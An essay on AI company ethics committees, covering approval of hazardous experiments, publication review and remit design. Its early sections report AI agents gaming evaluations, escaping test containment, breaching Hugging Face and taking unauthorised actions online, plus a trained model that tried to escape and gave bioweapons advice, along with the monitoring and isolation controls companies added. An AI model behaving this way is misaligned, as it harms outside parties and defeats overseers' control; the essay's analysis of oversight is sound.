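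Researchers also deliberately train harmful behaviour into models to learn how it arises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which researchers trained a large model on 80 real RL environments (practice tasks with a scoring system) where it could score highly by cheating. In later simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked simulated companies and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the cybersecurity simulations.

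The experiment produced useful evidence that cheating in training can lead to much more dangerous behaviour. It was also relatively safe, because another language model simulated the results of everything the model did, so its actions affected no real system. However, someone could still steal the model or use it by mistake. According to IT之家, OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training would have developers track every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data for other models or grading their work. A committee could also require the researchers to store the weights securely and agree on a date for deleting them.

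Agents with internet access are risky even when the task is harmless, because an agent that can read a website can often also send data to it. Some research needs a live connection, but much can use saved copies of web pages. In 2026, companies ran tests that combined several dangers: a model without its usual safeguards, a goal it couldn't easily reach, and a route to the internet.

### What went wrong in 2026

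In July, AI agents in internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI escaped the environment that was supposed to contain them and breached Hugging Face. No one had told them to attack another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to the agents trying to cheat on their tests by looking for solutions elsewhere.

The test was part of the problem. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). A reviewer who knew nothing about hacking could have asked beforehand whether every task had a solution, and what an agent was supposed to do if it couldn't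 find one.

OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, agent activity caused an outage in an internal service. Security staff opened an incident, repaired the service and closed one of the routes the agents had used. The cybersecurity evaluations then resumed, because the leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the earlier team's finding. Within days the agents were reaching the internet again. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents had broken into Hugging Face's production systems.

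The decision to restart was therefore the most important one. The staff who made it knew that the service was working again, but not why the agents had behaved as they did. OpenAI does not name anyone who approved the restart. It claims that its current monitoring, which did not cover these evaluations at the time, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, and the monitoring may work less well on the next one.

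METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. They could not fully examine the earlier decisions, because the warnings in May and the response to the outage fell outside those dates. An ethics committee that investigates an incident should be able to choose which period it examines.

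Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside evaluator's test environment was open to the internet by mistake, and the models had been told that they had no internet access. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had taken unauthorised actions online after the institute deliberately gave it internet access. The models ran without their cyber safeguards in all these tests.

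There may be many more cases. In a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, California's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The 80 incidents may differ greatly in seriousness.

### How approval changed at OpenAI

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored more limited code execution. Staff then reviewed each project to decide whether it could safely resume. Some projects restarted under the new controls, while others had to change first.

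On 18 August, a significant number of projects were still on hold because OpenAI had not yet moved them to more secure environments. The strictest requirements applied to cybersecurity work and to Astra. OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment research. It acknowledged that the changes had been very costly, had delayed its frontier research and had required the training pauses described earlier.

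OpenAI's technical report on the incident sets out separate rules for internet access. Technical controls prevent high-risk work from reaching the internet directly or through another system, although some of it can use saved pages. Other research can fetch live pages only if the company approves it case by case. By November OpenAI had gone further and considered it responsible to conduct frontier training with no live internet access.

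OpenAI is also specifying who may make decisions when a model misbehaves. According to the technical report, these include whether to pause or end the activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. If monitoring raises one of the most serious alerts, staff from the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is the right burden of proof, since nobody has to prove that an agent is dangerous before stopping it.

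OpenAI says that its investigation and repairs were subject to review through its usual safety governance, which includes the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee, but it does not say that either body approved individual experiments. Engineers were probably the right people to check most experiments, but the committee should at least have approved the standard they applied and decided cases where the research and security teams disagreed.

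### How approval changed at Anthropic

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. Before restarting the internal tests, it added software that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest tests to better-isolated systems. It paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for human review, and others for better monitoring software.

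Outside organisations that test unreleased Anthropic models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of rules:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
- The evaluator first asks the model to try to escape, under close supervision, and confirms that each task has a solution.
- The instructions state what the model may and may not touch.
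- A monitor follows the model's reasoning and actions, and stops the test if it goes outside the permitted scope.

If a test needs internet access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that exceeded its instructions. Anthropic follows the same rules in its own tests. These rules are more useful than a general promise to test responsibly because they are specific enough for a committee to check.

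Anthropic had already tried something similar with training. In April, its teams were producing RL environments faster than it could vet them, so for about a month it froze all changes to the environments in use. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before entering another training run.

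Even so, some bad environments got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Suppose 100 of a company's environments are flawed, software flags 90 of them, and reviewers dismiss a fifth of those warnings. The company then fixes 72 and trains on the other 28. Software that caught every flaw would still leave 20, whereas reviewers who never dismissed a correct warning would leave 10. Having a second reviewer check each dismissed warning may therefore help more than improving the software again. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

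In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that resemble the incidents, including a faulty task with no permitted solution. A committee should welcome such tests but not loosen an experiment's containment because a model has passed them.

### Experiments on AI systems themselves

Under the Common Rule, human subjects must be living people, so an AI model can't be one. Some people think future models, or even current ones, might have moral status, meaning that what happens to them would matter for their own sake. Experimenters routinely deceive models, alter their internal states and put them in situations that would distress a person. If models can suffer, some of this research might be wrong.

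One tentative proposal would adapt the IRB to such experiments. Reviewers would look for ways to reduce possible harm to the model without losing the scientific result. Researchers might monitor the model for signs of distress, stop a test that produced them, and tell the model afterwards that an upsetting scenario was invented. The proposal also has a practical purpose, because developers may one day want to offer a misaligned model something in return for its cooperation, and the model would have little reason to believe the offer if researchers had made many false ones in tests.

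Consent is the hardest part to adapt. Researchers could interview many copies of a model and cancel the experiment if too many refused, or they could let the model refuse a fixed share of experiments. With a limit of 1%, a model that faced 5,000 experiments could refuse 50. But a model that was hiding dangerous intentions would have good reason to refuse the 50 most likely to expose it. A refusal also doesn't prove that the model would suffer, since developers train models to produce certain answers about themselves. Full disclosure would ruin many safety tests, because a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. IRBs face the same problem in psychology and sometimes allow deception if the researchers explain it afterwards.

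Since nobody knows whether current models have experiences, giving them a veto over experiments would be premature. Precautions that take little effort are easier to justify. For example, a committee could ask researchers to explain why an experiment needs to produce apparent distress, and to run fewer repetitions if that would answer the question equally well. It should review dangerous experiments separately, so that a speculative harm to a model doesn't delay a test that protects people.

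### Would approval slow the wrong research?

Safety researchers have good reason to dislike approval requirements, because their work includes removing safeguards, training models to misbehave and looking for dangerous capabilities. A colleague who makes a model more capable may never run an experiment that sounds alarming. If the committee reviews whatever sounds dangerous, it could delay safety research while the rest of the company's work continues. The delays could also push researchers towards tests that sound safer but are less informative.

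The events of 2026 partly support this objection. The evaluations that Anthropic paused were safety tests, and OpenAI's freeze stopped alignment research along with everything else. OpenAI sensibly decided to move safety work to the new environments first, and a committee could likewise review safety research before other proposals. But the objection doesn't justify exempting safety research, which can also harm outsiders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a safety test.

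Standing approval would remove most of the delay. The committee would approve a class of experiments in advance, on written conditions, and a researcher whose experiment met them could register it and start the same day. The IRB's exemptions work similarly, as does the biosafety rule that lets some work start as soon as researchers give notice. Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators could serve as the conditions for cyber tests.

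| Class of experiment | Conditions for standing approval | When the full committee decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with safeguards removed | Verified isolation, live monitoring, solvable tasks | The model is much more capable than those already tested |
| Training harmful behaviour for study | Simulated tools, locked weights, a deletion date | The model would use real tools or leave the research team |
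| Agents with internet access | Reading from an approved list of sites | The agent can write to outside systems, or has reduced safeguards |

Suppose a company runs 500 hazardous experiments a year and each full review takes eight working days. Reviewing them all would add 4,000 working days of waiting. If 450 qualify for standing approval and each takes an hour to check, the total falls to about 456 days, and the committee can spend its time on the other 50.

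Standing approval has a weakness, because familiar experiments can become dangerous. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment for its July evaluations, so a committee might well have included those evaluations in an approved class. Standing approval has to lapse when the company tests a substantially more capable model, changes the environment, or sees an agent do something that nobody can explain. Any employee should be able to report such an event, and someone who doesn't depend on the experiment's results should decide whether it can restart.

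Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to suspend the evaluations in late May, when one of its teams noticed the unauthorised internet access. That was more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The suspension might have delayed the cybersecurity researchers by a few weeks. After the breach, OpenAI had to halt much more than those evaluations, and many projects were still on hold a month later.

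## Should it approve what researchers publish?

Large AI companies often review their researchers' papers before publication. A company may hold a paper back because it would help someone cause harm, help competitors, or embarrass the company. An ethics committee exists to protect people outside the company, so it has good reason to restrict dangerous papers but should not guard the company's secrets or reputation. In practice, companies often check for all three concerns in one review.

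### Why outsiders can't tell which reason applied

Suppose researchers find a way to bypass the safety filters of their company's chatbot. Attackers could copy the method, competitors could learn how the filters work, and journalists could report that the filters fail, so a security specialist, a patent lawyer and a press officer might all want to cut the same paragraph. If they comment through one procedure, the researchers get a single answer. Outsiders never see the draft and may not know that it exists.

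The company also has an incentive to describe every cut as a safety measure, because safety sounds better than secrecy or embarrassment. Partnership on AI, which coordinates discussion between companies and other groups, ran a project on publication norms for AI research. One problem it lists is that a company may protect its intellectual property with an overly strict policy and call this responsible publication.

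The changes reviewers request can suggest whether they are worried about attackers or bad publicity. Reviewers worried about attackers will want to remove the working details but can leave the conclusion alone, while those worried about publicity will soften the conclusion and may not care about the details.

### The case for review

In 2018 a journal published a paper on how to synthesise horsepox, although microbiologists feared it could help someone bring back smallpox, a related virus that vaccination had eradicated. The basic argument for reviewing papers as well as experiments is that a paper can help others misuse a method even if the laboratory work was safe.

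Partnership on AI nevertheless thinks the responsible choice is usually to publish as openly as possible, because other scientists can then check the results and work on defences. It also asks whether malicious people are short of ideas or short of resources. A lone criminal could do little with a training method that needs 10,000 specialised chips, but may need only a short prompt that defeats a chatbot's filters. The committee should therefore ask who could use the paper, and what it would let them do that they can't do already.

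Researchers may play down a danger because they need publications for their careers, and a cautious reviewer may find it easier to refuse a harmless paper than to defend publishing it. Partnership on AI also warns that researchers will avoid a cumbersome review, and suggests a quick way to clear low-risk work.

Schuett and colleagues expect that most AI companies have a policy on information hazards but keep it private. An exception is Conjecture, a small AI safety company that published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in 2022. Conjecture worried that its research might reveal ways to make AI more capable and so leave less time to make it safe. Under the policy, staff may discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, a private project only with certain groups, and a public project with anyone. A coordinator knows about every secret and private project and settles doubts. Before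 a private project becomes public, all its members must agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Conjecture was still recruiting those outsiders when it published the policy.

Conjecture states that the policy does not cover risks to its reputation. This limit is valuable because staff can object if a manager invokes the policy to avoid bad press. But Conjecture's main examples of hazards are code, techniques and theories for training networks faster, which any competitor would want. An outsider could not tell whether the company kept such a technique secret to protect the world or to protect its own lead, and the company might sincerely have both motives.

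The policy also strongly favours secrecy. Anyone can ask to make a new project secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. A single project member can block publication. By default, staff share secrets verbally rather than in writing, which makes leaks less likely but leaves little to check later. Such caution may suit a small company whose staff believe in it, but managers in a large company with products to sell could use the same rules to hide almost anything.

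### Options between publishing and withholding

| Option | When it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Someone can use the time to fix the flaw | Nobody fixes it, or another group publishes first |
| Redaction | The danger lies in a few details | Readers work out what is missing |
| Sharing with selected researchers | Defenders need the full method | Someone leaks it, or the company picks only friendly researchers |
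| Findings without methods | The public needs a warning | Other scientists can't check the result |

Delaying publication works best in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker before the public. Partnership on AI points out that AI researchers often have nobody to tell. A method for making convincing fake videos exploits a weakness in human eyesight, which no company can repair. Waiting to publish it achieves little unless people who build software to detect fakes can use the time.

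The company can also decide in advance how a delay will end. It can announce a publication date, wait until safeguards are ready, wait for an event such as another group's paper, or set a date to reconsider. An announced publication date protects researchers best, because the company then has to give a new reason for extending the delay.

Redaction is difficult because readers may be able to work out what was removed. Partnership on AI imagines an organisation that publishes only the parts of a study it considers harmless, and a student who reconstructs the rest. Before a redacted paper is published, someone who didn't work on it should try to do the same.

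If the committee shares the full method, it should share it with only a few people. Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is 21% (0.95^30). For five people, it is about 77%. Five may be enough to confirm a result when the company doesn't publish the method, so that readers don't have to rely on the company's claim alone.

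### Google's "sensitive topics" review

In 2020 Google added a review for papers on sensitive topics, on top of its standard check for problems such as leaked trade secrets, according to *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Dave and Dastin, Reuters, 2020). Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. Reuters found dozens of other topics on Google's list of sensitive subjects, including the oil industry, China, religion and biases in Google's own services.

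Google declined to comment, but an internal page said that seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Some research on the list does raise such issues. Software that classifies people by race can harm them, and a review might prevent that. But Google handled ethics and reputation in a single procedure, and public relations staff have no special knowledge of harm to others.

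In at least three cases, reviewers asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. A manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. Their draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote instead that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and they removed all references to Google products.

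Another paper showed that AI systems could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data. The authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. The authors then cut a passage saying this might infringe copyright or violate European privacy law, and Google published the rest. Google's lawyers may have had a fair objection to computer scientists giving legal opinions. But the finding, which would have interested anyone hunting for private data, stayed in, and the cut passage would mainly have hurt Google. The review seems to have protected the company more than the people whose data was at risk.

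### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

Earlier that December, Google had lost Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, in a dispute over a paper called "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes a draft in which the researchers warned that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb abusive language from datasets too large to check, draw effort away from other research, and can fool people with convincing text. Google's search engine already relied on such a model.

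Gebru and Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, each gave an account in emails that appear in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. According to Dean, the authors shared the paper one day before its deadline instead of the two weeks Google required, and submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers then found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she would leave unless she was told whom Dean had consulted and exactly what they had said. Google accepted what it considered her resignation.

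Gebru says Google fired her. She had told the policy and public relations staff about the paper before writing it, and sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. Her manager's manager then ordered her to retract it by the following week. She could not find out who had objected, and heard the objections only when her manager read them aloud from a confidential document.

Google employees supported her in a public letter, which said the authors had no chance to revise the paper although the final version was not due for more than a month, VentureBeat (2020) reported. Google's internal approvals were often late, with 41% coming after the deadline, according to figures from the letter in Vice. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

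Dean may have been right that the paper left out relevant research. But that is normally a reason to ask for revisions, and Emily Bender, a co-author at the University of Washington, said she was open to adding references. Google instead ordered its employees to withdraw the paper or remove their names, which suggests that something else mattered too, though outsiders can't establish what. Dave and Dastin could not determine whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics review. Gebru's demand for the reviewers' names was harder to grant, because anonymous reviewers can speak more freely, but Google could still have given her their objections in writing.

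### Tighter rules at DeepMind and Meta

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. It cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Authors now needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) relayed statements from three former scientists that DeepMind was reluctant to publish work that could help competitors or make Google's Gemini models look weak. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to research elsewhere.

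A six-month embargo makes sense for trade secrets, because a technical lead in AI fades quickly. Six months is an arbitrary delay for a dangerous method, unless someone uses the time to prepare a defence. DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. It might have wanted to give OpenAI time to fix them, or to avoid a feud.

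In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, told Semafor that commercial pressure meant companies could no longer share some research as openly. He called this a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

DeepMind may have lost some researchers because of the restrictions. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported data from the firm Zeki showing that DeepMind's share of hires for research and advanced engineering jobs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% three years later. Zeki thinks the publication rules may have contributed. Competitors were also offering enormous salaries and shares, so the rules can't explain the whole decline.

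In 2025, Meta added another review for papers from its FAIR laboratory. Yann LeCun, the laboratory's co-founder, was so bothered by the changes that he talked to colleagues about resigning as its chief scientist, according to The Information. Meta denied that it had prevented researchers from publishing, according to heise online's *FAIR*. Both accounts could be true, since a review can discourage or delay papers without forbidding any.

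### Economic research at OpenAI

At least two people left OpenAI's economic research team in 2025 over limits on what they could publish, according to a WIRED report summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. WIRED's sources said the company had become more guarded about negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. Tom Cunningham, who left in September, told colleagues that the team faced a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) included OpenAI's response that it had only expanded the team's scope.

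These accounts rest largely on people who were unhappy at OpenAI, and they include no specific example of a paper the company suppressed. The reporting line is stronger evidence. OpenAI's chief economist, who reportedly managed the research, answered to Chris Lehane, the executive in charge of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control. Even if Lehane never intervened in a paper, his staff could guess which findings he would welcome.

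Restrictions can also build up without anyone intending to hide bad news. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024 partly because of publishing constraints. He said OpenAI had become so prominent, and people reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought was important.

An estimate of job losses is not much of an information hazard, because nobody can use it as a weapon, but a manager could still claim that it would cause panic. Schuett and colleagues mention that publications can fuel harmful narratives, such as talk of an AI "arms race". A committee should be very reluctant to restrict a paper for that reason, since almost any unwelcome finding supports a narrative that someone considers harmful.

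### A rule and two papers

A better rule would let an ethics committee restrict a paper only to prevent harm to others. The committee would have to tell the authors in writing who might be hurt, how, and which part of the paper would contribute. The authors could appeal to someone who took no part in the decision, perhaps an outside expert bound to confidentiality. Partnership on AI has suggested a pool of such experts for difficult cases. Managers could still restrict a paper to protect trade secrets, but they would have to do it in their own name, not the committee's.

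Suppose a team finds prompts that make its company's chatbot and two competitors' chatbots explain how to produce a nerve agent. The committee can easily name the harm. It has the team warn both competitors, delays the paper by 90 days and removes the prompts, but leaves in the finding and a proposed defence. If 1,000 malicious readers could have copied the prompts and only 20 can reconstruct them, removing the prompts stops 98% of those readers. The other 20 are the most skilled, so all three companies still have to fix the flaw.

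The researchers appeal because a similar prompt is already on a public forum. The outside expert tries the public prompt, finds that it works on only one of the three chatbots, and upholds the restriction. If it had worked on all three, removing the prompts would have protected almost nobody.

Another team has run an approved trial with 8,000 users of the company's companion chatbot. After two months, those who received a more affectionate version saw their friends less often. The press office wants to stop the paper because it will alarm customers. A senior scientist objects that users may have reported their social lives inaccurately. The product team doesn't want competitors to learn which settings made the chatbot affectionate.

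The committee rejects the press office's request, because alarm among customers is mainly a problem for the company, and some customers may have good reason to be alarmed. It leaves the scientist's objection to the authors and the journal's reviewers, and the authors add a paragraph about it. It requires the authors to remove two quoted conversations from which a reader could identify the users. The settings are a trade secret, so the committee leaves them to management, which may remove them as long as the finding remains.

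Under this rule, management could still withhold the whole paper for commercial reasons. But a manager would have to sign that decision, and could not tell the authors that the ethics committee had asked for it.

Research that makes AI more capable is harder to judge, because publishing it could both help competitors and speed up a dangerous technology. The committee can ask whether the company plans to use the research in its own models. Managers who call a training method too dangerous to publish but intend to use it in their next model may sincerely believe they are more careful than their competitors. They should have to defend that belief in writing, with evidence about their own safeguards.

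## How should the committee's remit be drawn?

A committee's remit is the set of decisions it may or must review. A committee that reviews only frontier models will miss other harmful systems, such as a scheduling tool that puts the wrong hospital patients at the back of the queue. Reviewing everything would include that tool, but the committee may not reach it until after it has reviewed trivial changes such as a new font. The remit has to fall somewhere between these extremes, and any remit will leave out some decisions that need review and include some that don't.

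The people who decide which projects fall under the remit hold much of the committee's power. If a product manager marks a project "low risk" and nobody checks, the committee won't review it, however expert or independent its members are.

### How many serious cases can a screen miss?

Suppose a company starts 1,000 projects a year, of which 20 could seriously harm people outside it. Nobody knows in advance which 20, so the company screens every project, perhaps with a questionnaire, and sends the flagged ones to the committee. Each review takes ten hours of work in total.

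| | Narrow screen | Wide screen |
|---|---|---|
| Serious projects caught | 16 of 20 (80%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Other projects flagged | 98 of 980 (10%) | 294 of 980 (30%) |
| Projects the committee reviews | 114 | 313 |
| Serious projects missed | 4 | 1 |
| Hours of review | 1,140 | 3,130 |

The wide screen takes 1,990 more hours and catches three more serious projects, or one for every 663 extra hours. At $200 an hour, catching each additional project costs about $133,000. If a typical serious project would do millions of dollars of damage, the wide screen saves far more than it costs.

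This calculation assumes that reviewers are as alert for the 300th case as for the tenth. But about one flagged project in seven is serious under the narrow screen and only about one in 16 under the wide one, and people who rarely find a problem stop expecting one. If reviewers recognise 95% of the serious projects under the narrow screen but only 80% under the wide one, they find about 15 either way (16 × 0.95 = 19 × 0.80 = 15.2), and the company gains nothing from the extra 1,990 hours of review.

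A quick check between the screen and the committee could help. An experienced reviewer might spend half an hour on each of the 313 projects that the wide screen flags. If this person keeps 18 of the 19 serious ones and drops 80% of the others, the committee receives 77 projects. The reviewer and the committee then spend about 927 hours in total, less than under the narrow screen, and the company misses two serious projects instead of four. Half an hour may be too short to sort projects this well. A company could test this by giving the same projects to two people and comparing their answers.

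### Fixed lists and thresholds

A company can select cases for review with a fixed list of decisions, measurable thresholds, triggers based on harm, referrals from staff, or a right for the committee to call in any project. Most companies will need several of these, because each misses different cases.

A fixed list names decisions that always go to the committee, such as publishing a model's weights. Staff can apply it without judging how dangerous a project is, and an auditor can easily check whether they did. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, for example, describes a category of "restricted uses" of AI, which the company's Office of Responsible AI defines and periodically updates.

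The updates matter because a list can only include what its writers have thought of. A list from 2020 would probably not have included agents that operate a computer on their own. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes an Emerging Technologies programme, started in 2025, to examine such agents, chatbots with long-term memory and other capabilities that the company's formal policies may not yet address.

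Teams can also get around a list by renaming what they do. If "launches" need approval, a team may call its launch a preview, a pilot or a small trial, like Bing's in India. The list should therefore describe an event that requires approval whatever the team calls it, such as the first time anyone outside the company can use the model.

Under a threshold rule, the committee reviews a project when a number exceeds a set limit. The number might be the computing power used in a training run, a model's score on a test of dangerous capability, or the number of users. Thresholds prevent long arguments about whether a project is important, but the number is only a proxy for harm. With a threshold of a million users, the committee would review a new button in a popular app but not a program that ten officials use to rank a million benefit claims. Counting the people a system affects would work better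 than counting its users.

A threshold also tempts teams to stay just below it. Suppose the committee reviews every training run that costs more than $10 million. A team with a $24 million plan could train the model in three runs of $8 million, each starting where the last one ended, and the committee would see none of them. The remedy is to apply the threshold to the total cost of all the training that went into a model, including the earlier models it was built on. Companies learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a sensible threshold for computing power may be too high two years later.

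### Microsoft's harm triggers

A harm trigger asks what could happen to people if the company goes ahead. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme reviews a system if its foreseeable use or misuse could have any of these effects:

- It could have serious consequences for someone's legal status or opportunities in life, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury. Microsoft's example is a safety alert system in an industrial workplace.
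- It could restrict or undermine human rights. Cameras with image recognition in public spaces, for instance, could discourage people from assembling.

The word "misuse" is important, because without it a team could avoid review by describing only the use it intends.

The programme received more than 450 cases from July 2025 to June 2026, nearly a quarter of the more than 1,900 it has processed since 2019. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or other systems that act with some autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. About a fifth of the custom systems were for healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth were for financial services. The triggers seem to catch new kinds of risk, since few companies were selling agents in 2019. The figures don't show how many sensitive projects Microsoft's staff failed to submit.

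Harm triggers work better for applications than for general-purpose models. People could foreseeably misuse almost any capable chatbot to hurt someone, so staff who read the triggers literally would have to refer nearly every chatbot, while staff who read them loosely might refer none. A company should put general-purpose models on its fixed list and use harm triggers for the products it builds with them.

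Teams can also split projects to avoid harm triggers. One team builds software that scores patients' risk of complications, and another builds software that sorts a waiting list by any score. Each team can truthfully answer that its software does not decide who gets treatment. The form should therefore ask which product the work will become part of, and the committee should review that product.

Microsoft also conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI features and products in the same 12 months. Employees answer a small set of factual questions, and software then matches the project to the relevant requirements. Microsoft has added checks that the resulting assessments fit the product. Factual questions are a good choice because people disagree less about whether teenagers will use a product than about whether it is risky.

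### Referral by teams and staff

A team may not recognise the risk in its own project, or may not want to. This is a weakness of relying on teams to refer their own risky projects to the committee, even though they usually know those projects best.

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), studied this problem at a technology organisation in 2023. They sat in on about 22 hours of governance meetings, project meetings and working sessions, and interviewed five staff members. The organisation had templates, training and a governance team that patiently coached people, but most data scientists ignored the templates or did the minimum. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, he or she immediately replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Another team filled in its assessment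 afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had led staff to associate ethics with race and gender, so that a project involving neither seemed safe. They studied only one organisation and were not allowed to record the meetings, but they heard similar stories from colleagues elsewhere.

They then tried to make harm easier to imagine, with software that used a language model to write short, surprising stories about how a person's own project could hurt someone. In one example, maintenance software puts off repairing a building's accessible lift because few people use it, and the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside. In a study with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read more ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. The study was too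 short to show whether the effect lasts. The stories could help catch more serious cases, but they could also increase false alarms, because a longer list of harms may include many far-fetched ones.

Other research also suggests that companies shouldn't rely on teams to refer their own work for review. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, most of them based on interviews. It finds progress. Before about 2022, staff often discovered biased models by accident and depended on a few volunteers to fix them. Later studies describe specialised jobs, compulsory checklists and oversight boards with members from several departments.

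However, more than 120 of the studies found that even people formally responsible for this work often lacked the necessary training, and a similar number found that companies gave it a lower priority than other AI development. Some studies also reported confusion about who was responsible for keeping records. The review has limits, since five of its nine authors work at Microsoft and only nine of the studies included participants from Asia.

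Privacy came first in all four studies that compared practitioners' concerns, which Deng and colleagues attribute to existing privacy laws. Staff will probably refer the harms they know from the law and overlook newer ones, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The public may also worry about different things. In a survey that Deng and colleagues describe, they gave more weight than practitioners to transparency, accountability and privacy. A company should ask people outside the industry what its triggers are missing before it adopts them.

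Some teams will make the opposite mistake and refer everything, so that they can share the blame if something goes wrong. The committee can discourage this by returning trivial cases within a day or two, with a sentence explaining why they did not need review.

Any employee should also be able to refer a project to the committee, including another team's. Microsoft recently updated its whistleblower policy to address concerns about AI, but an engineer who is merely uneasy may not want to become a whistleblower. An ordinary referral form lets the engineer ask for a review without accusing anyone of misconduct.

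### Calling in a project

If the committee can call in any project for review, a team can't avoid review by wording its answers carefully. But the committee can do this only if it knows what the company is working on. Axon, for instance, announced plans for taser-equipped drones without first consulting its ethics board. The company therefore needs a register that briefly describes every project. To keep teams from leaving projects off, it can refuse computing time to any project that isn't registered.

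Comparing several projects in the register at once may help the committee choose among them. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes research in which practitioners assessed several ideas for AI products side by side. They could tell high-risk ideas from lower-risk ones that were worth refining, and they rejected some mainly for ethical reasons. These were early ideas, so little work was lost when one was rejected. A committee may find the comparison harder once teams have spent months on their projects.

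Members may hesitate to call in a project for review because doing so suggests that they distrust the team. They could agree to call in two projects every month, even when nothing looks wrong. Teams would then have less reason to take a review personally, and the committee would get into the habit of calling projects in.

### Meta's automated reviews

In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, which cover privacy, harm to children, misinformation and other risks of new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Human reviewers used to approve each feature before it reached users. NPR's report, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), draws on internal documents to describe the new process. The product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that lists risks and requirements. The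 team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but human review is no longer the default, and Allyn and Bond reported that product teams now decide which projects receive it.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He had seen some earlier self-assessments turn into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He also thought automation could improve the process if Meta did not push it too far.

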